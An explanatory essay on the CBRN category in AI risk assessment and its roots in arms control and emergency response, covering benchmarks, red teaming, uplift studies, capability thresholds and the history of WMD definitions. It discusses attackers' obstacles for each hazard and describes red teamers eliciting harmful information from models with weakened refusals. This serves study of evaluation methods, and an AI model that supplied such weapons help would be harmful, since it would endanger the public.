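# How AI Risk Assessment Adopted the CBRN Category

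## The four hazards and the basic terms of AI risk assessment

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. For decades diplomats, soldiers and emergency planners have used this label, or earlier versions of it, for weapons and materials that could harm large numbers of people. AI developers have since adopted it, and many test new models before release to see whether they could help someone make or obtain a CBRN weapon. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists CBRN threats as one of three areas of emerging consensus, alongside advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes CBRN among its four "systemic risks", as Chin notes in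 *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

The four hazards share a label but differ widely in what a weapon requires and how much harm it can do. Someone trying to build a nuclear weapon needs a rare material that states guard closely, whereas the harder part of making a biological weapon may be laboratory skill. A nuclear explosion can destroy a city, while most radiological devices would probably kill few people beyond those caught in the blast. A language model can supply information and advice but not physical materials, so how much it adds to the danger depends heavily on the hazard.

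### What the four words mean

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical used to cause harm or death. A biological weapon is a pathogen (such as a bacterium or virus) or a toxin released to cause disease, death or incapacitation in people, animals or plants. Both definitions follow the glossary in Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks. Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, can fit both definitions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts ricin as a biological hazard, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also lists it.

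Radiological and nuclear weapons both involve radioactive material, and people often confuse them. A radiological weapon causes harm by spreading radioactive material or exposing people to radiation, without a nuclear explosion. The best-known type is the dirty bomb, which combines a conventional explosive with radioactive material. The explosive produces the entire blast, while the radioactive material adds contamination and, depending on the dose, a health risk.

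A nuclear weapon gets its explosive energy from fission (splitting heavy atomic nuclei) or fusion (joining light ones). It needs what US law calls special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain forms of uranium. The radioactive sources commonly used in hospitals and factories cannot sustain the chain reaction that a nuclear explosion requires, so stealing one would not help someone build a nuclear weapon.

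The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian radioactive material, says in its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* (2022) that a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb. A nuclear bomb could spread radiation over thousands of square miles, while a dirty bomb could spread it over a few blocks or miles. Most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and the conventional explosive would do more harm. The NRC therefore prefers the phrase "weapon of mass disruption". It expects the likely results to be fear, contaminated property and an expensive clean-up. There was no attack to check these predictions against as of November 2022, when a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that nobody had ever detonated a dirty bomb.

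The table below gives typical cases. Individual weapons within a row can differ a great deal.

| Hazard | Typical scale of harm | Main obstacle for an attacker | Treaty or regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Usually local, among people near the release | Regulated materials, plus the skill and equipment to work with them | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Biological | From a few people to an epidemic, if the agent spreads from person to person | Laboratory skill, plus access to agents and equipment | Biological Weapons Convention |
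| Radiological | Few deaths from radiation in most cases; fear, contamination and economic loss | Material: a sufficiently dangerous radioactive source | No dedicated treaty; national licensing and security rules for sources |
| Nuclear | Destruction on the scale of a city, with fallout well beyond it | Material: weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, then expertise and equipment | Non-Proliferation Treaty |

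The column of obstacles matters most for AI. A radiological device requires little technical knowledge compared with a nuclear one, according to the background page *Radiological Dispersion Device*, and its ingredients are easier to get than weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Dirty Bombs*, the main difficulty is acquiring the radioactive material. If that is right, a model that explains the technical side well lowers a barrier that was already low, and the main protection is control of the radioactive sources. The NRC and the US states that share its work administer more than 22,000 licences for radioactive materials, the vast majority of which would be useless in such a device. With nuclear weapons, a lack of material can stop even a very knowledgeable attacker.

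Advice could plausibly matter more for biological weapons, because part of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab and seldom write down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that models can now supply some of this knowledge. It also notes that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hold novices back, for both chemical and biological weapons.

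International law treats the four unevenly. The chemical and biological conventions each ban a whole class of weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons but leaves five recognised nuclear states with theirs. *Steps to building a common roadmap towards a world without nuclear weapons*, a 2025 draft resolution at the United Nations, calls the treaty the cornerstone of the nuclear regime. Radiological weapons have no treaty of their own. Committees of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, began work towards one in 1980 and were still working on one in 1992, according to UN General Assembly resolution 78/51, *Radiological weapons* (2023). The Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 4 with 13 abstentions. The draft urged negotiations on a binding ban and, according to the United Nations summary, stressed that radiological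 weapons are a category "distinct and separate from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons".

### Four overlapping labels

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) is the older diplomatic term. A UN commission defined it in 1948, and governments have since defined it in many other ways. NBC (nuclear, biological and chemical) was the Cold War military grouping. CBRN added radiological weapons, and CBRNE also includes explosives.

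Officials do not consistently distinguish between these labels. A US congressional committee treated CBRN weapons and WMD as the same thing on its page *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and described their possible consequences as catastrophic without singling out any of the four. The NRC, as noted above, says a dirty bomb is not a WMD. By contrast, the US legal definition, reproduced in the FBI's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, includes bombs, rockets and grenades. Because definitions of WMD differ, it helps to check which one an AI policy document uses.

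### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators rely mainly on question sets, red teaming and uplift studies. These differ a good deal in cost and in what they can establish.

A question set, or benchmark, is a fixed series of questions or tasks with a standard method of scoring, often with human experts' scores for comparison. It is quick to run and makes models easy to compare. A benchmark can cover less than its title implies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used set, as covering biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, which leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. No person uses the model during the test, so a high score is evidence only about the model's own knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology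 laboratory protocols. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found substantial uncertainty about what such results mean for real-world risk.

In red teaming, experts try to get a model to produce harmful behaviour or information. They can follow up a promising answer, change their approach and find problems that nobody thought to include in a question set. Developers often give them a version of the model that refuses less, because a determined user may find a way round the refusals and because testers can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. A skilled tester's success proves that the model can produce something dangerous, but Gupta and colleagues argue that it does not show that non-experts would systematically do better with the model than without it.

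Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that uplift should be a core safety metric, and they criticise the field for relying on static benchmarks and red teaming when the quantity of interest is a change in human ability. Measuring uplift requires human participants and a comparison group. In the basic design, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls a controlled trial, one group works with the model and another without it, and the difference in their results is the estimate of uplift.

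Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a more elaborate version across all four hazards. People with little relevant training wrote attack plans under controlled conditions. Group A planned on day one with ordinary internet search and revised on day two with a model, group B planned on day one with search only, and group C had the model from the start. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from scored its steps for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. From the scores the researchers calculated two quantities:

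- Generative uplift, the help a model gives in creating a plan, is the difference between group C's average and the day-one average of groups A and B together.
- Revisionist uplift, the help it gives in improving an existing plan, is the change in group A's average from day one to day two.

The estimate of generative uplift is the less confounded of the two. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of group A's improvement could reflect a second day's work. The study also set the same minimum for all four hazards, with every scenario aiming for at least 100 casualties. A nuclear explosion could cause far more, while most dirty bombs, if the NRC is right, would cause fewer through radiation.

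Making a weapon takes more than a written plan, but testing whether AI helps with the later steps is hard because a realistic study could itself break national security laws or the weapons conventions. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a pharmaceutical. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier studies using biological stand-ins found little or no effect, though their samples were small and possibly unrepresentative, while a 2025 study by Anthropic found that models without safeguards gave substantial help compared with the internet alone.

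Since uplift studies are slow and expensive, developers tend to start with simpler tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common sequence. If a new model scores below an older one that its developer has already judged safe, testing may stop there. If not, evaluators choose a bottleneck, an ability that experts believe attackers lack, and check whether the model supplies it. If no bottleneck remains, they can simulate a large part of an attack with human participants. The second step depends on choosing the right bottleneck, which differs among the four hazards. Testing for laboratory skill makes sense in biology, but a test of technical knowledge may reveal little about the risk when what attackers lack is plutonium.

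### Thresholds and safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make a CBRN weapon. A safety framework is the developer's published policy that links test results and thresholds to decisions about training and release. Under such a framework, if a model reaches a threshold, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. Many frameworks add a later check on whether the risk remaining after those protections is acceptable.

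A developer can strengthen safeguards without proof that a model has reached the relevant threshold. Anthropic did so when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though its tests had not shown this.

The result of a risk assessment depends heavily on what the developer compares its model with. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic's initial assessments used a fixed 2023 baseline, whereas Microsoft compared a model with the tools available at the time, including models that anyone could download. With a fixed baseline, a model's help still counts as added risk even after such help has become common. A moving baseline excludes what people can already do without the model, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each release adds a little risk and no single release exceeds the threshold.

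A capability threshold also differs from a risk threshold, which concerns the probability and severity of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of success, for example because the material was out of reach. It nevertheless recommends a cautious threshold based on how useful the model is, because reliable estimates of that chance do not exist. This choice is defensible under uncertainty, but it means that a model can cross a "CBRN" threshold on knowledge alone, even for a hazard where knowledge was never the main obstacle.

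### Weapon-making help and nuclear command

The nuclear part of CBRN assessment covers AI help with making or obtaining a nuclear weapon, not the use of AI in nuclear command. Command systems are the sensors, communications and procedures through which a state's leaders receive warning of an attack and decide whether to use weapons they already have. The dangers of using AI there include false alarms, rushed decisions and bad advice in a crisis. These dangers do not depend on uplift to a novice, and a filter that blocks questions about weapon design would not prevent them.

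Papers sometimes mix the two subjects. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* lists "escalating conflict" beside the semi-autonomous planning of chemical reactions in its table of evidence on CBRN weapons. Planning a reaction could be a step towards making a weapon, whereas escalation concerns how those who already have weapons behave. A model that is useless to someone trying to build a bomb might still be dangerous as a crisis adviser, and a CBRN evaluation would not detect that danger.

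## Weapons of mass destruction as a category in arms control

The older category, weapons of mass destruction, grew out of the first attempts to control the atomic bomb. In November 1945, US President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration that sought to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction" from national arsenals. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) traces the official language of mass destruction back at least as far as this declaration. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had led American wartime research, helped draft it and wanted wording broad enough to cover biological weapons, although the passage named only atomic weapons.

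### How a committee drew the line

The UN General Assembly adopted the wording in its first resolution, in January 1946. The resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways to eliminate these weapons. In 1947 the Security Council created a second body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, and diplomats had to decide which body would handle which weapons.

The United States proposed a definition to settle this. According to the second commission's report, *Résolutions adoptées par la Commission des armements de type classique* (1948), the American delegation argued that the commission needed a definition to determine which weapons fell within its competence. TIME's *Armaments* reported that Franklin A. Lindsay, a US adviser, suggested a definition based on the scale of harm, covering anything that could do as much damage as "a plague, a flood, a famine or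 an earthquake".

In a resolution of 12 August 1948, the commission told the Security Council that its own jurisdiction covered all armaments and armed forces except atomic weapons and weapons of mass destruction. It defined the excluded weapons with a list: "atomic explosive weapons, radio active material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effect.

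The definition has no minimum number of deaths or area of damage, and it does not rank the weapons it lists. It uses destructive effect only as a test for future weapons, and that test is loose. A new weapon qualifies if its destructive effect is comparable to that of the atomic bomb or any other weapon on the list, so matching a chemical weapon would be enough.

The Soviet Union opposed the division between conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. Its delegates called it artificial and predicted that it would lead the commission into an impasse. They wanted a single programme that would cut conventional forces, ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. According to the commission's report, the United States replied that atomic energy needed separate controls because a plant producing it also produces the explosive for atomic bombs. This was a good reason for treating atomic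 weapons separately, but it did not explain why chemical and biological weapons belonged with them. According to a United Nations summary record, a delegate in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, observed early on that atomic and biological weapons "raised very different questions".

The 1948 definition is weak evidence that the four hazards are alike. The UN used it to divide work between two of its bodies, and grouping weapons can be convenient for that purpose even if they differ in how dangerous they are or what controls they need.

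### Radiological weapons and the later treaties

The UN's original definition of weapons of mass destruction, from 1948, included "radio active material weapons", which diplomats now call radiological weapons. The R in CBRN is therefore older than the acronym. Their inclusion did not depend on any record of use, and the United Nations (1985) disarmament yearbook still described radiological weapons as not known to exist. The yearbook dated UN work on a ban to 1969, when Malta initiated a General Assembly resolution on radiological warfare "conducted independently of nuclear explosions".

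By then the broader term had entered treaty law. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states agreed not to put nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" into orbit or station them elsewhere in space. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 has a similar rule for the ocean floor. As Enemark points out, neither treaty defines the term.

The General Assembly returned to the 1948 definition in 1977, during a debate about weapons that had not yet been invented. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a general agreement against new types of weapons of mass destruction, with agreements on specific weapons where necessary. A mostly Western group preferred to consider bans on particular new weapons once they had been identified. The two sides' drafts, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (1977), became parts A and B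 of Resolution 32/84.

Part B, the Western text, reaffirmed the 1948 definition, including its list. The Soviet Union abstained on it in committee, and the United States abstained on part A. The General Assembly adopted part B on 12 December 1977 by 102 votes to 1, with 28 abstentions, and part A by 110 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions. The definition had wide support, but it was also one side's position in a Cold War dispute over how to ban future weapons.

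Part A also took note of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on prohibiting radiological weapons. In 1979 the two governments submitted a joint treaty proposal to the disarmament committee in Geneva. States never adopted it, so radiological weapons, which were on the UN's original list, still have no treaty of their own.

### Carus's six families of definitions

Outside the UN, the meaning of the term varied much more. Enemark writes that until around the 1991 Gulf War, "weapons of mass destruction" almost always referred only to nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, President John F. Kennedy used a version of the phrase for missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. By 1989 President George H.W. Bush appeared to have mainly chemical weapons in mind. American officials then began to use the term far more often, and government bodies wrote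 definitions to suit their own work.

Seth Carus, a specialist at the US National Defense University, found over 40 official definitions of weapons of mass destruction in a 2006 survey and more than 50 in a later edition. Most of them fall into six families. The table applies each family to two test cases.

| What counts as a weapon of mass destruction | Does a small dirty bomb count? | Does a large truck bomb count? |
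|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (NBC) | No | No |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) | Yes | No |
| CBRN weapons and high explosives (CBRNE) | Yes | Yes |
| CBRN weapons, but only those able to cause mass destruction or mass casualties | Probably not | No |
| Any weapon able to cause mass destruction or mass casualties, whether or not it is a CBRN weapon | Probably not | Possibly |
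| Weapons of mass destruction or mass effect, which can include CBRNE weapons and other means of massive disruption, such as cyberattacks | Possibly, through disruption | Possibly |

The first three families define the category by type of weapon, and the other three define it wholly or partly by what the weapon can do. Lindsay's 1947 proposal would fall into the fifth. The 1948 definition is closest to the second but adds a clause on future weapons. Several later agreements belong to the first. The guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 export-control arrangement, use "weapons of mass destruction" to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 uses the phrase once, in its preamble, and then refers to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The definition in US criminal law is closest to the third because it is broad enough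 to cover ordinary bombs.

Whether a prediction about weapons of mass destruction comes true can depend on how the term is defined. In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress concluded that terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. That forecast was almost certain to come true if high explosives count, but it failed if only nuclear weapons do. Readers need to know which definition a forecaster used to judge how alarming the forecast is.

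### Hard cases for "mass destruction"

Despite the term "mass destruction", the 1948 list was not based on how much destruction a weapon causes. It leaves out the weapons used in some of the deadliest attacks in history. By Enemark's figures, one night of firebombing killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo in March 1945, and a week of conventional bombing killed around 50,000 in Hamburg in 1943, while the atomic bomb killed 68,000 in Hiroshima. Estimates for the atomic bombs vary widely, and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky put the combined toll of Hiroshima and Nagasaki at about a quarter of a million. Even so, a large incendiary raid and an early atomic bomb killed on a broadly similar scale.

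Chemical and biological attacks have mostly been far less deadly. Members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. In 1984, members of another cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed nobody. The worst chemical attack that Enemark lists, on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, killed up to 5,000 people, but Iraqi forces also used conventional munitions there. In the First World War, gas caused less than one per cent of battle deaths.

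No threshold based on these death tolls reproduces the official list. A threshold low enough to include the Tokyo subway attack would also include many ordinary bombings. One high enough to exclude the firebombing of Dresden, which killed an estimated 25,000 people, would also exclude Halabja. Excluding the Tokyo firebombing would mean excluding Hiroshima too, by Enemark's figure.

Counting deaths per weapon gives a more sensible answer for nuclear weapons. The Tokyo raid took hundreds of aircraft, while the Hiroshima attack took one bomb. Panofsky (1998) explained in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* why this matters for defence. In the Second World War, British defences shot down roughly one in ten attacking German aircraft. At that rate, an attacking force would have about 35% of its aircraft left after ten sorties (0.9^10), so it could not keep up the campaign,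 and London survived. The same defences would have been almost useless against large thermonuclear weapons, because one warhead getting through would have destroyed most of the city.

The per-weapon measure does not rescue the rest of the category. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, compared hypothetical attacks on a city like Washington. Enemark reproduces its estimates:

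| Weapon | Estimated deaths, delivery by missile | Estimated deaths, more efficient delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 60 to 200 | 300 to 8,000 |
| Anthrax | 30,000 to 100,000 | 130,000 to 3 million |
| Hiroshima-size atomic bomb | 23,000 to 80,000 | No separate estimate |
| One-megaton hydrogen bomb | 570,000 to 1.9 million | No separate estimate |

In the missile case, the hydrogen bomb kills 9,500 times as many people as sarin at both ends of the range. The range for anthrax overlaps with that of the atomic bomb, and its highest figure is more than 50% above the hydrogen bomb's highest. Enemark is scathing about these numbers because the agency itself called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary" and people who cite the numbers usually leave that out. The criticism of their precision is fair, but nobody has carried out an attack of this kind, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions, and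 the few small attacks on record do not show that a large one is impossible. The width of the anthrax range may be the most useful thing in the table, because the harm from a biological weapon depends so heavily on the agent, the delivery, the weather and the medical response that a single label describes it badly.

### The case against the category

Panofsky objected that grouping the three classes together made each harder to control. They differ in destructive power, military use and how well defences work against them. Nuclear weapons can multiply the explosive power of a military payload by up to a million, and no shield against them is good enough. Gas masks and protective clothing work quite well against chemical and biological agents, and vaccines can help if the defender knows the agent. Macfarlane (2005) likewise noted that detection, antidotes and protective clothing can greatly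 reduce casualties from such attacks. Panofsky wanted to take chemical weapons out of the category and suggested calling them "weapons of terror" instead.

The treaties' uneven treatment of these weapons made the grouping stranger still, since five states could lawfully keep nuclear weapons, the most destructive of them. Panofsky also wrote that some uses of nuclear weapons remained legal. *The 1996 ICJ Opinion and the Legality of Nuclear Weapons* (1998), a letter in the same journal, disputed this. The International Court of Justice had found their use or threatened use generally illegal, leaving open only the extreme case in which a state's survival was at stake. Given this correction, nuclear weapons differ less from chemical and biological weapons in the legality of their use, though they still differ in the legality of possession.

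Panofsky worried about deterrence in particular. Because the United States had given up chemical and biological weapons, it could not threaten to answer a chemical or biological attack in kind. It could rely on conventional forces or hint at a nuclear response. Such a hint might deter an attacker, but it would also weaken American promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had renounced them.

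In *The End of “WMD”*, Cirincione (2005) announced that the Carnegie Endowment's reference book on proliferation, *Deadly Arsenals*, would stop using the term "weapons of mass destruction." He argued that the phrase "confuses officials, befuddles the public" and supports policies that a more accurate assessment would not justify. The new edition's subtitle listed nuclear, biological and chemical threats separately.

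Enemark developed the policy argument in most detail, and his argument is strongest on preventing proliferation. Nuclear controls focus on scarce materials and equipment that inspectors can count and navies can intercept. Most biological agents are found in nature and in many laboratories, and the knowledge needed to misuse them spreads through ordinary science. The Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003, a US-led effort to intercept shipments of "WMD and related materials", suits the nuclear problem much better than the biological one. In 2009, five members of a US biosecurity advisory board complained about the "nuclearization of biology".

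The response to an attack also differs by weapon. Everyone would notice a nuclear explosion at once, whereas doctors might be the first to suspect a biological attack, days later. Investigators took more than a year to connect the Oregon salmonella outbreak to the cult that caused it.

The category can also distort negotiations. In 2004 President Bashar Assad said that Syria would give up its chemical and biological capability only if Israel gave up its nuclear arsenal. Enemark thinks that nuclear-armed states would see this as a poor bargain, and that the shared label makes it look more reasonable than it is. He may overestimate the label's effect. A weaker state has an obvious interest in giving up whatever weapons it has if its rival gives up its most powerful ones, and Assad could have made the same offer without the term "weapons of mass destruction".

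Another criticism is that threats were exaggerated. In *Sanctions of Mass Destruction*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, John Mueller and Karl Mueller argued that small problems seemed larger after the Cold War because the big ones had gone. They considered Iraq and North Korea, poor countries with almost no allies, minor dangers compared with Stalin's Soviet Union or Mao's China.

*WMD, WMD, WMD* (Oren and Solomon, 2014) explains the part the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" played in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It uses securitisation theory, which studies how speaking of something as a threat can turn it into a security emergency. Oren and Solomon compared the phrase to a chant, whereas the usual view is that the Bush administration made a factual claim about Iraq and the public judged whether to believe it. In their account, officials repeated an ambiguous phrase, journalists and the public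 repeated it after them, and a general sense of danger grew although people did not agree on what the words meant or on whether to go to war. They argued that the ambiguity helped because people with different weapons in mind could all join in.

*Duelfer 5 Years Later ... WMD as a scare tactic*, an earlier article by the same two scholars, notes that the 1,200-member Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. The theory fits the episode well, but the episode cannot show how much of the alarm came from the phrase itself. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so people had reasons to believe the accusation regardless of how often it was repeated. Enemark makes the narrower, more plausible point that the war might have been harder to justify if its supporters had presented it only as chemical and biological disarmament.

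### Carus's reply

Carus thought it was probably too late to abandon the term "weapons of mass destruction." It had become part of American political language and also appeared in arms control treaties, where Carus argued it had a precise meaning. Carus believed that the diplomats who negotiated the Outer Space and Seabed treaties had the 1948 definition in mind, and found it "inconceivable" that they thought the term could mean whatever anyone wanted.

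Enemark answered that habits of speech can change. The US National Security Strategy used the abbreviation "WMD" 31 times in 1998 and not once in 2010, although the full phrase still appeared six times. On the treaties, Enemark argued that international law has no authoritative definition of the term and that the 1948 text was deliberately vague to leave room for future weapons. Enemark even thought it unclear whether the Outer Space Treaty prohibits chemical or biological weapons in space, and proposed replacing the phrase everywhere with "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

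Carus makes the stronger argument about the treaties. The 1948 definition's clause on future weapons is vague, but the four classes named before it are clear, and the definition is hard to read as excluding lethal chemical weapons. The General Assembly's 1977 vote also supports Carus, but only partly, because Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states and the Soviet Union, a party to both treaties, had abstained on the definition in committee.

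Enemark's substitution would also have a drawback that the article does not discuss, because it would drop radiological weapons. The 1948 definition names these weapons, and no other treaty bans them as a class. On Carus's reading, the Outer Space Treaty already forbids placing one in orbit, but under the new wording it would not.

In *Weapons of Mass Destruction and US Foreign Policy*, Michelle Bentley takes a different view from both. Bentley argues that critics of "weapons of mass destruction" overlook how political language works because they treat the term as a description that is either accurate or inaccurate. According to an E-International Relations review, Bentley uses cases including the UN disarmament talks and the Outer Space and Seabed treaties to show that American officials' definitions depended on their interests and the context. If so, proving that chemical weapons are much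 less destructive than nuclear ones will not be enough to make people drop the term, because they may find its breadth useful.

Critics of the category have to answer one moral argument for keeping the weapons together. The philosopher Tony Coady observed that conventional bombing need not be as indiscriminate as it was at Dresden and Tokyo, whereas weapons of mass destruction seem by their nature to violate the rule against attacking civilians. Enemark replied that people condemn poison and disease because of how they kill, and would still do so without a term that refers to scale. This reply is persuasive for chemical and biological weapons. It also implies that a shared taboo, like a shared place on a UN list, is a poor guide to how many people each weapon could kill or how hard it is to obtain.

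## CBRN as a category in homeland security and emergency response

Arms control debates were about which weapons governments should give up and how inspectors could check that they had. During the 1990s, American officials used much the same list of weapons to prepare for attacks by small groups. Cults and terrorist cells do not sign treaties and may have no territory to threaten with retaliation, so more of the work fell to customs officers, police, fire crews and hospitals.

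According to Cahill in *The Vocabulary of Terror*, American civil defence planners in the 1950s and 1960s mostly prepared for nuclear attack by another state, usually the Soviet Union or China. Two attacks in the spring of 1995, with sarin in Tokyo and a truck bomb in Oklahoma City, made smaller attacks hard to ignore. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, under which federal teams trained emergency services in the country's largest cities.

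### From ABC to CBRNE

The oldest military acronym for these weapons was ABC, for atomic, biological and chemical. West Germany grouped the same three classes in its 1954 promise not to manufacture such weapons on its territory. NBC, which became the usual term in the US military during the Cold War, replaced "atomic" with "nuclear", which better covers hydrogen bombs. For soldiers it was largely a label for protection, such as the NBC suit, which was supposed to let its wearer keep fighting on contaminated ground.

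Neither acronym had a letter for radiological weapons, although the UN's 1948 definition had named them. Armies did not need one as long as they expected radioactivity only from nuclear explosions. Terrorism changed this, because a group that could not build a nuclear bomb might still build a dirty bomb. Cahill links the interest in dirty bombs to the emergence of "stateless terrorists". The term CBRN became popular in 1998, in discussions of terrorism. The Gilmore Commission, a panel advising the president and Congress on preparedness for terrorist attacks with such weapons, used the term in its first annual report in December 1999.

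CBRNE added explosives, the weapon that terrorists use most. The addition also suits the way incidents unfold, because a bomb squad called to a suspicious package cannot know in advance whether it contains something worse than explosives. In October 2004 the US Army activated a command with CBRNE in its name, which brought chemical specialists and bomb disposal troops together. Cahill, a former emergency planner, attributes the popularity of CBRNE to the fact that one term covers every threat on the list.

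These dates mark additions to the vocabulary, since the older terms stayed in use. Each letter in CBRN also came to cover more. Cahill's chemical category includes hazardous industrial chemicals and even pepper spray, which negotiators discussing state arsenals would not have called a weapon of mass destruction.

### Why the four hazards look alike at the scene

A fire crew arriving at a building where people are collapsing may not know whether the cause is a chemical, a radioactive material or something else, so it needs one procedure that works before anyone has identified the hazard. This need arises in several parts of the crew's job and is the best practical reason for the CBRN category.

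Responders start with detection, using different instruments for different hazards but following a similar routine of approaching carefully, taking readings, collecting samples and marking off the contaminated area. A radiation detector gives a reading within seconds, while confirming a biological agent usually requires a laboratory. Until the results are in, responders have to allow for several possibilities.

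Responders can use much of the same protective equipment against chemical, biological and radiological hazards. A respirator and a sealed suit keep vapour, droplets and dust out of the lungs and off the skin, whether the dust is toxic, infectious or radioactive. But penetrating radiation passes through the suit, so crews near a strong source also have to limit their time there and keep their distance.

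Decontamination starts in much the same way for all CBRN hazards, with removing clothes and washing, but its urgency varies. A patient exposed to a nerve agent needs it within minutes, while washing does nothing for someone who breathed in a pathogen days earlier. Hospitals must also sort large numbers of patients without contaminating their staff. After the Tokyo attack, some hospital workers developed symptoms from sarin that patients had carried in on their clothes.

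The scene of a CBRN attack is also a crime scene. Investigators have to wear protective suits while they gather evidence, and they have to record who has handled it. They also need a laboratory willing to accept material that could be poisonous, infectious or radioactive. Police forces have good reason to build a single capability for all four types of attack.

CBRN incidents are most alike when the release happens at one location and is small enough for local services to survive it, such as a toxic gas in a station or a dirty bomb in a street. Even for responders, nuclear explosions and covert biological attacks fit the group less well. A nuclear explosion could destroy the fire stations and hospitals that were supposed to respond, and a covert biological attack might have no scene, only patients turning up at different clinics.

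The category has a bigger limitation when it is used to judge what attackers can do. Responders begin work after someone has already stolen the radioactive source, grown the pathogen or acquired the plutonium, and a decontamination crew does not need to know how difficult that was. Overlap in protective suits and decontamination showers is therefore not evidence that attackers face the same obstacles with each weapon. It also does not show where outside advice, from a person or an AI model, would make the most difference.

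### American definitions, from grenades to mass casualties

The Violent Crime Control and Law Enforcement Act of 1994 made it a federal crime to use a weapon of mass destruction, or to attempt or conspire to use one. The definition covered poison gas, disease organisms and weapons designed to release dangerous radiation. It also covered any "destructive device", a term from existing firearms law that includes bombs, grenades, mines and many rockets. The law sets no minimum for deaths or damage, so a single grenade counts as a weapon of mass destruction.

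The Oklahoma City case became the best-known early use of the weapon of mass destruction charge. Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 people on 19 April 1995, and prosecutors charged him and Terry Nichols with using a weapon of mass destruction and conspiring to do so. In 1997 one jury convicted McVeigh on both counts, and another convicted Nichols of the conspiracy but not the use. Few people would object to calling McVeigh's bomb a weapon of mass destruction, but prosecutors later brought the same charge over the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which two homemade bombs killed three people.

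The broad statutory definition makes sense in criminal law. Prosecutors can charge one offence, with penalties up to life imprisonment, or death if someone dies, without arguing about whether a bomb was large enough to qualify. But the definition is almost useless as a guide to danger, because an AI policy that adopted it word for word would put advice on a grenade in the same class as advice on a nuclear weapon.

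The Defense Department moved towards the broad meaning and then away from it. Its 1998 revision counted high explosives as weapons of mass destruction, alongside nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, if they could cause a high order of destruction or kill large numbers of people. This was awkward for the department because a heavy conventional air raid by its own aircraft could qualify as an attack with weapons of mass destruction. The wording also fitted badly with the Outer Space Treaty, which bans such weapons in orbit, because nobody had understood that ban to depend on the size of a conventional bomb.

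In 2009 the department replaced the definition with one limited to CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". The definition no longer covered explosives or, on a strict reading, a dirty bomb too small to cause mass casualties. A federal court would still treat such a bomb as a weapon of mass destruction.

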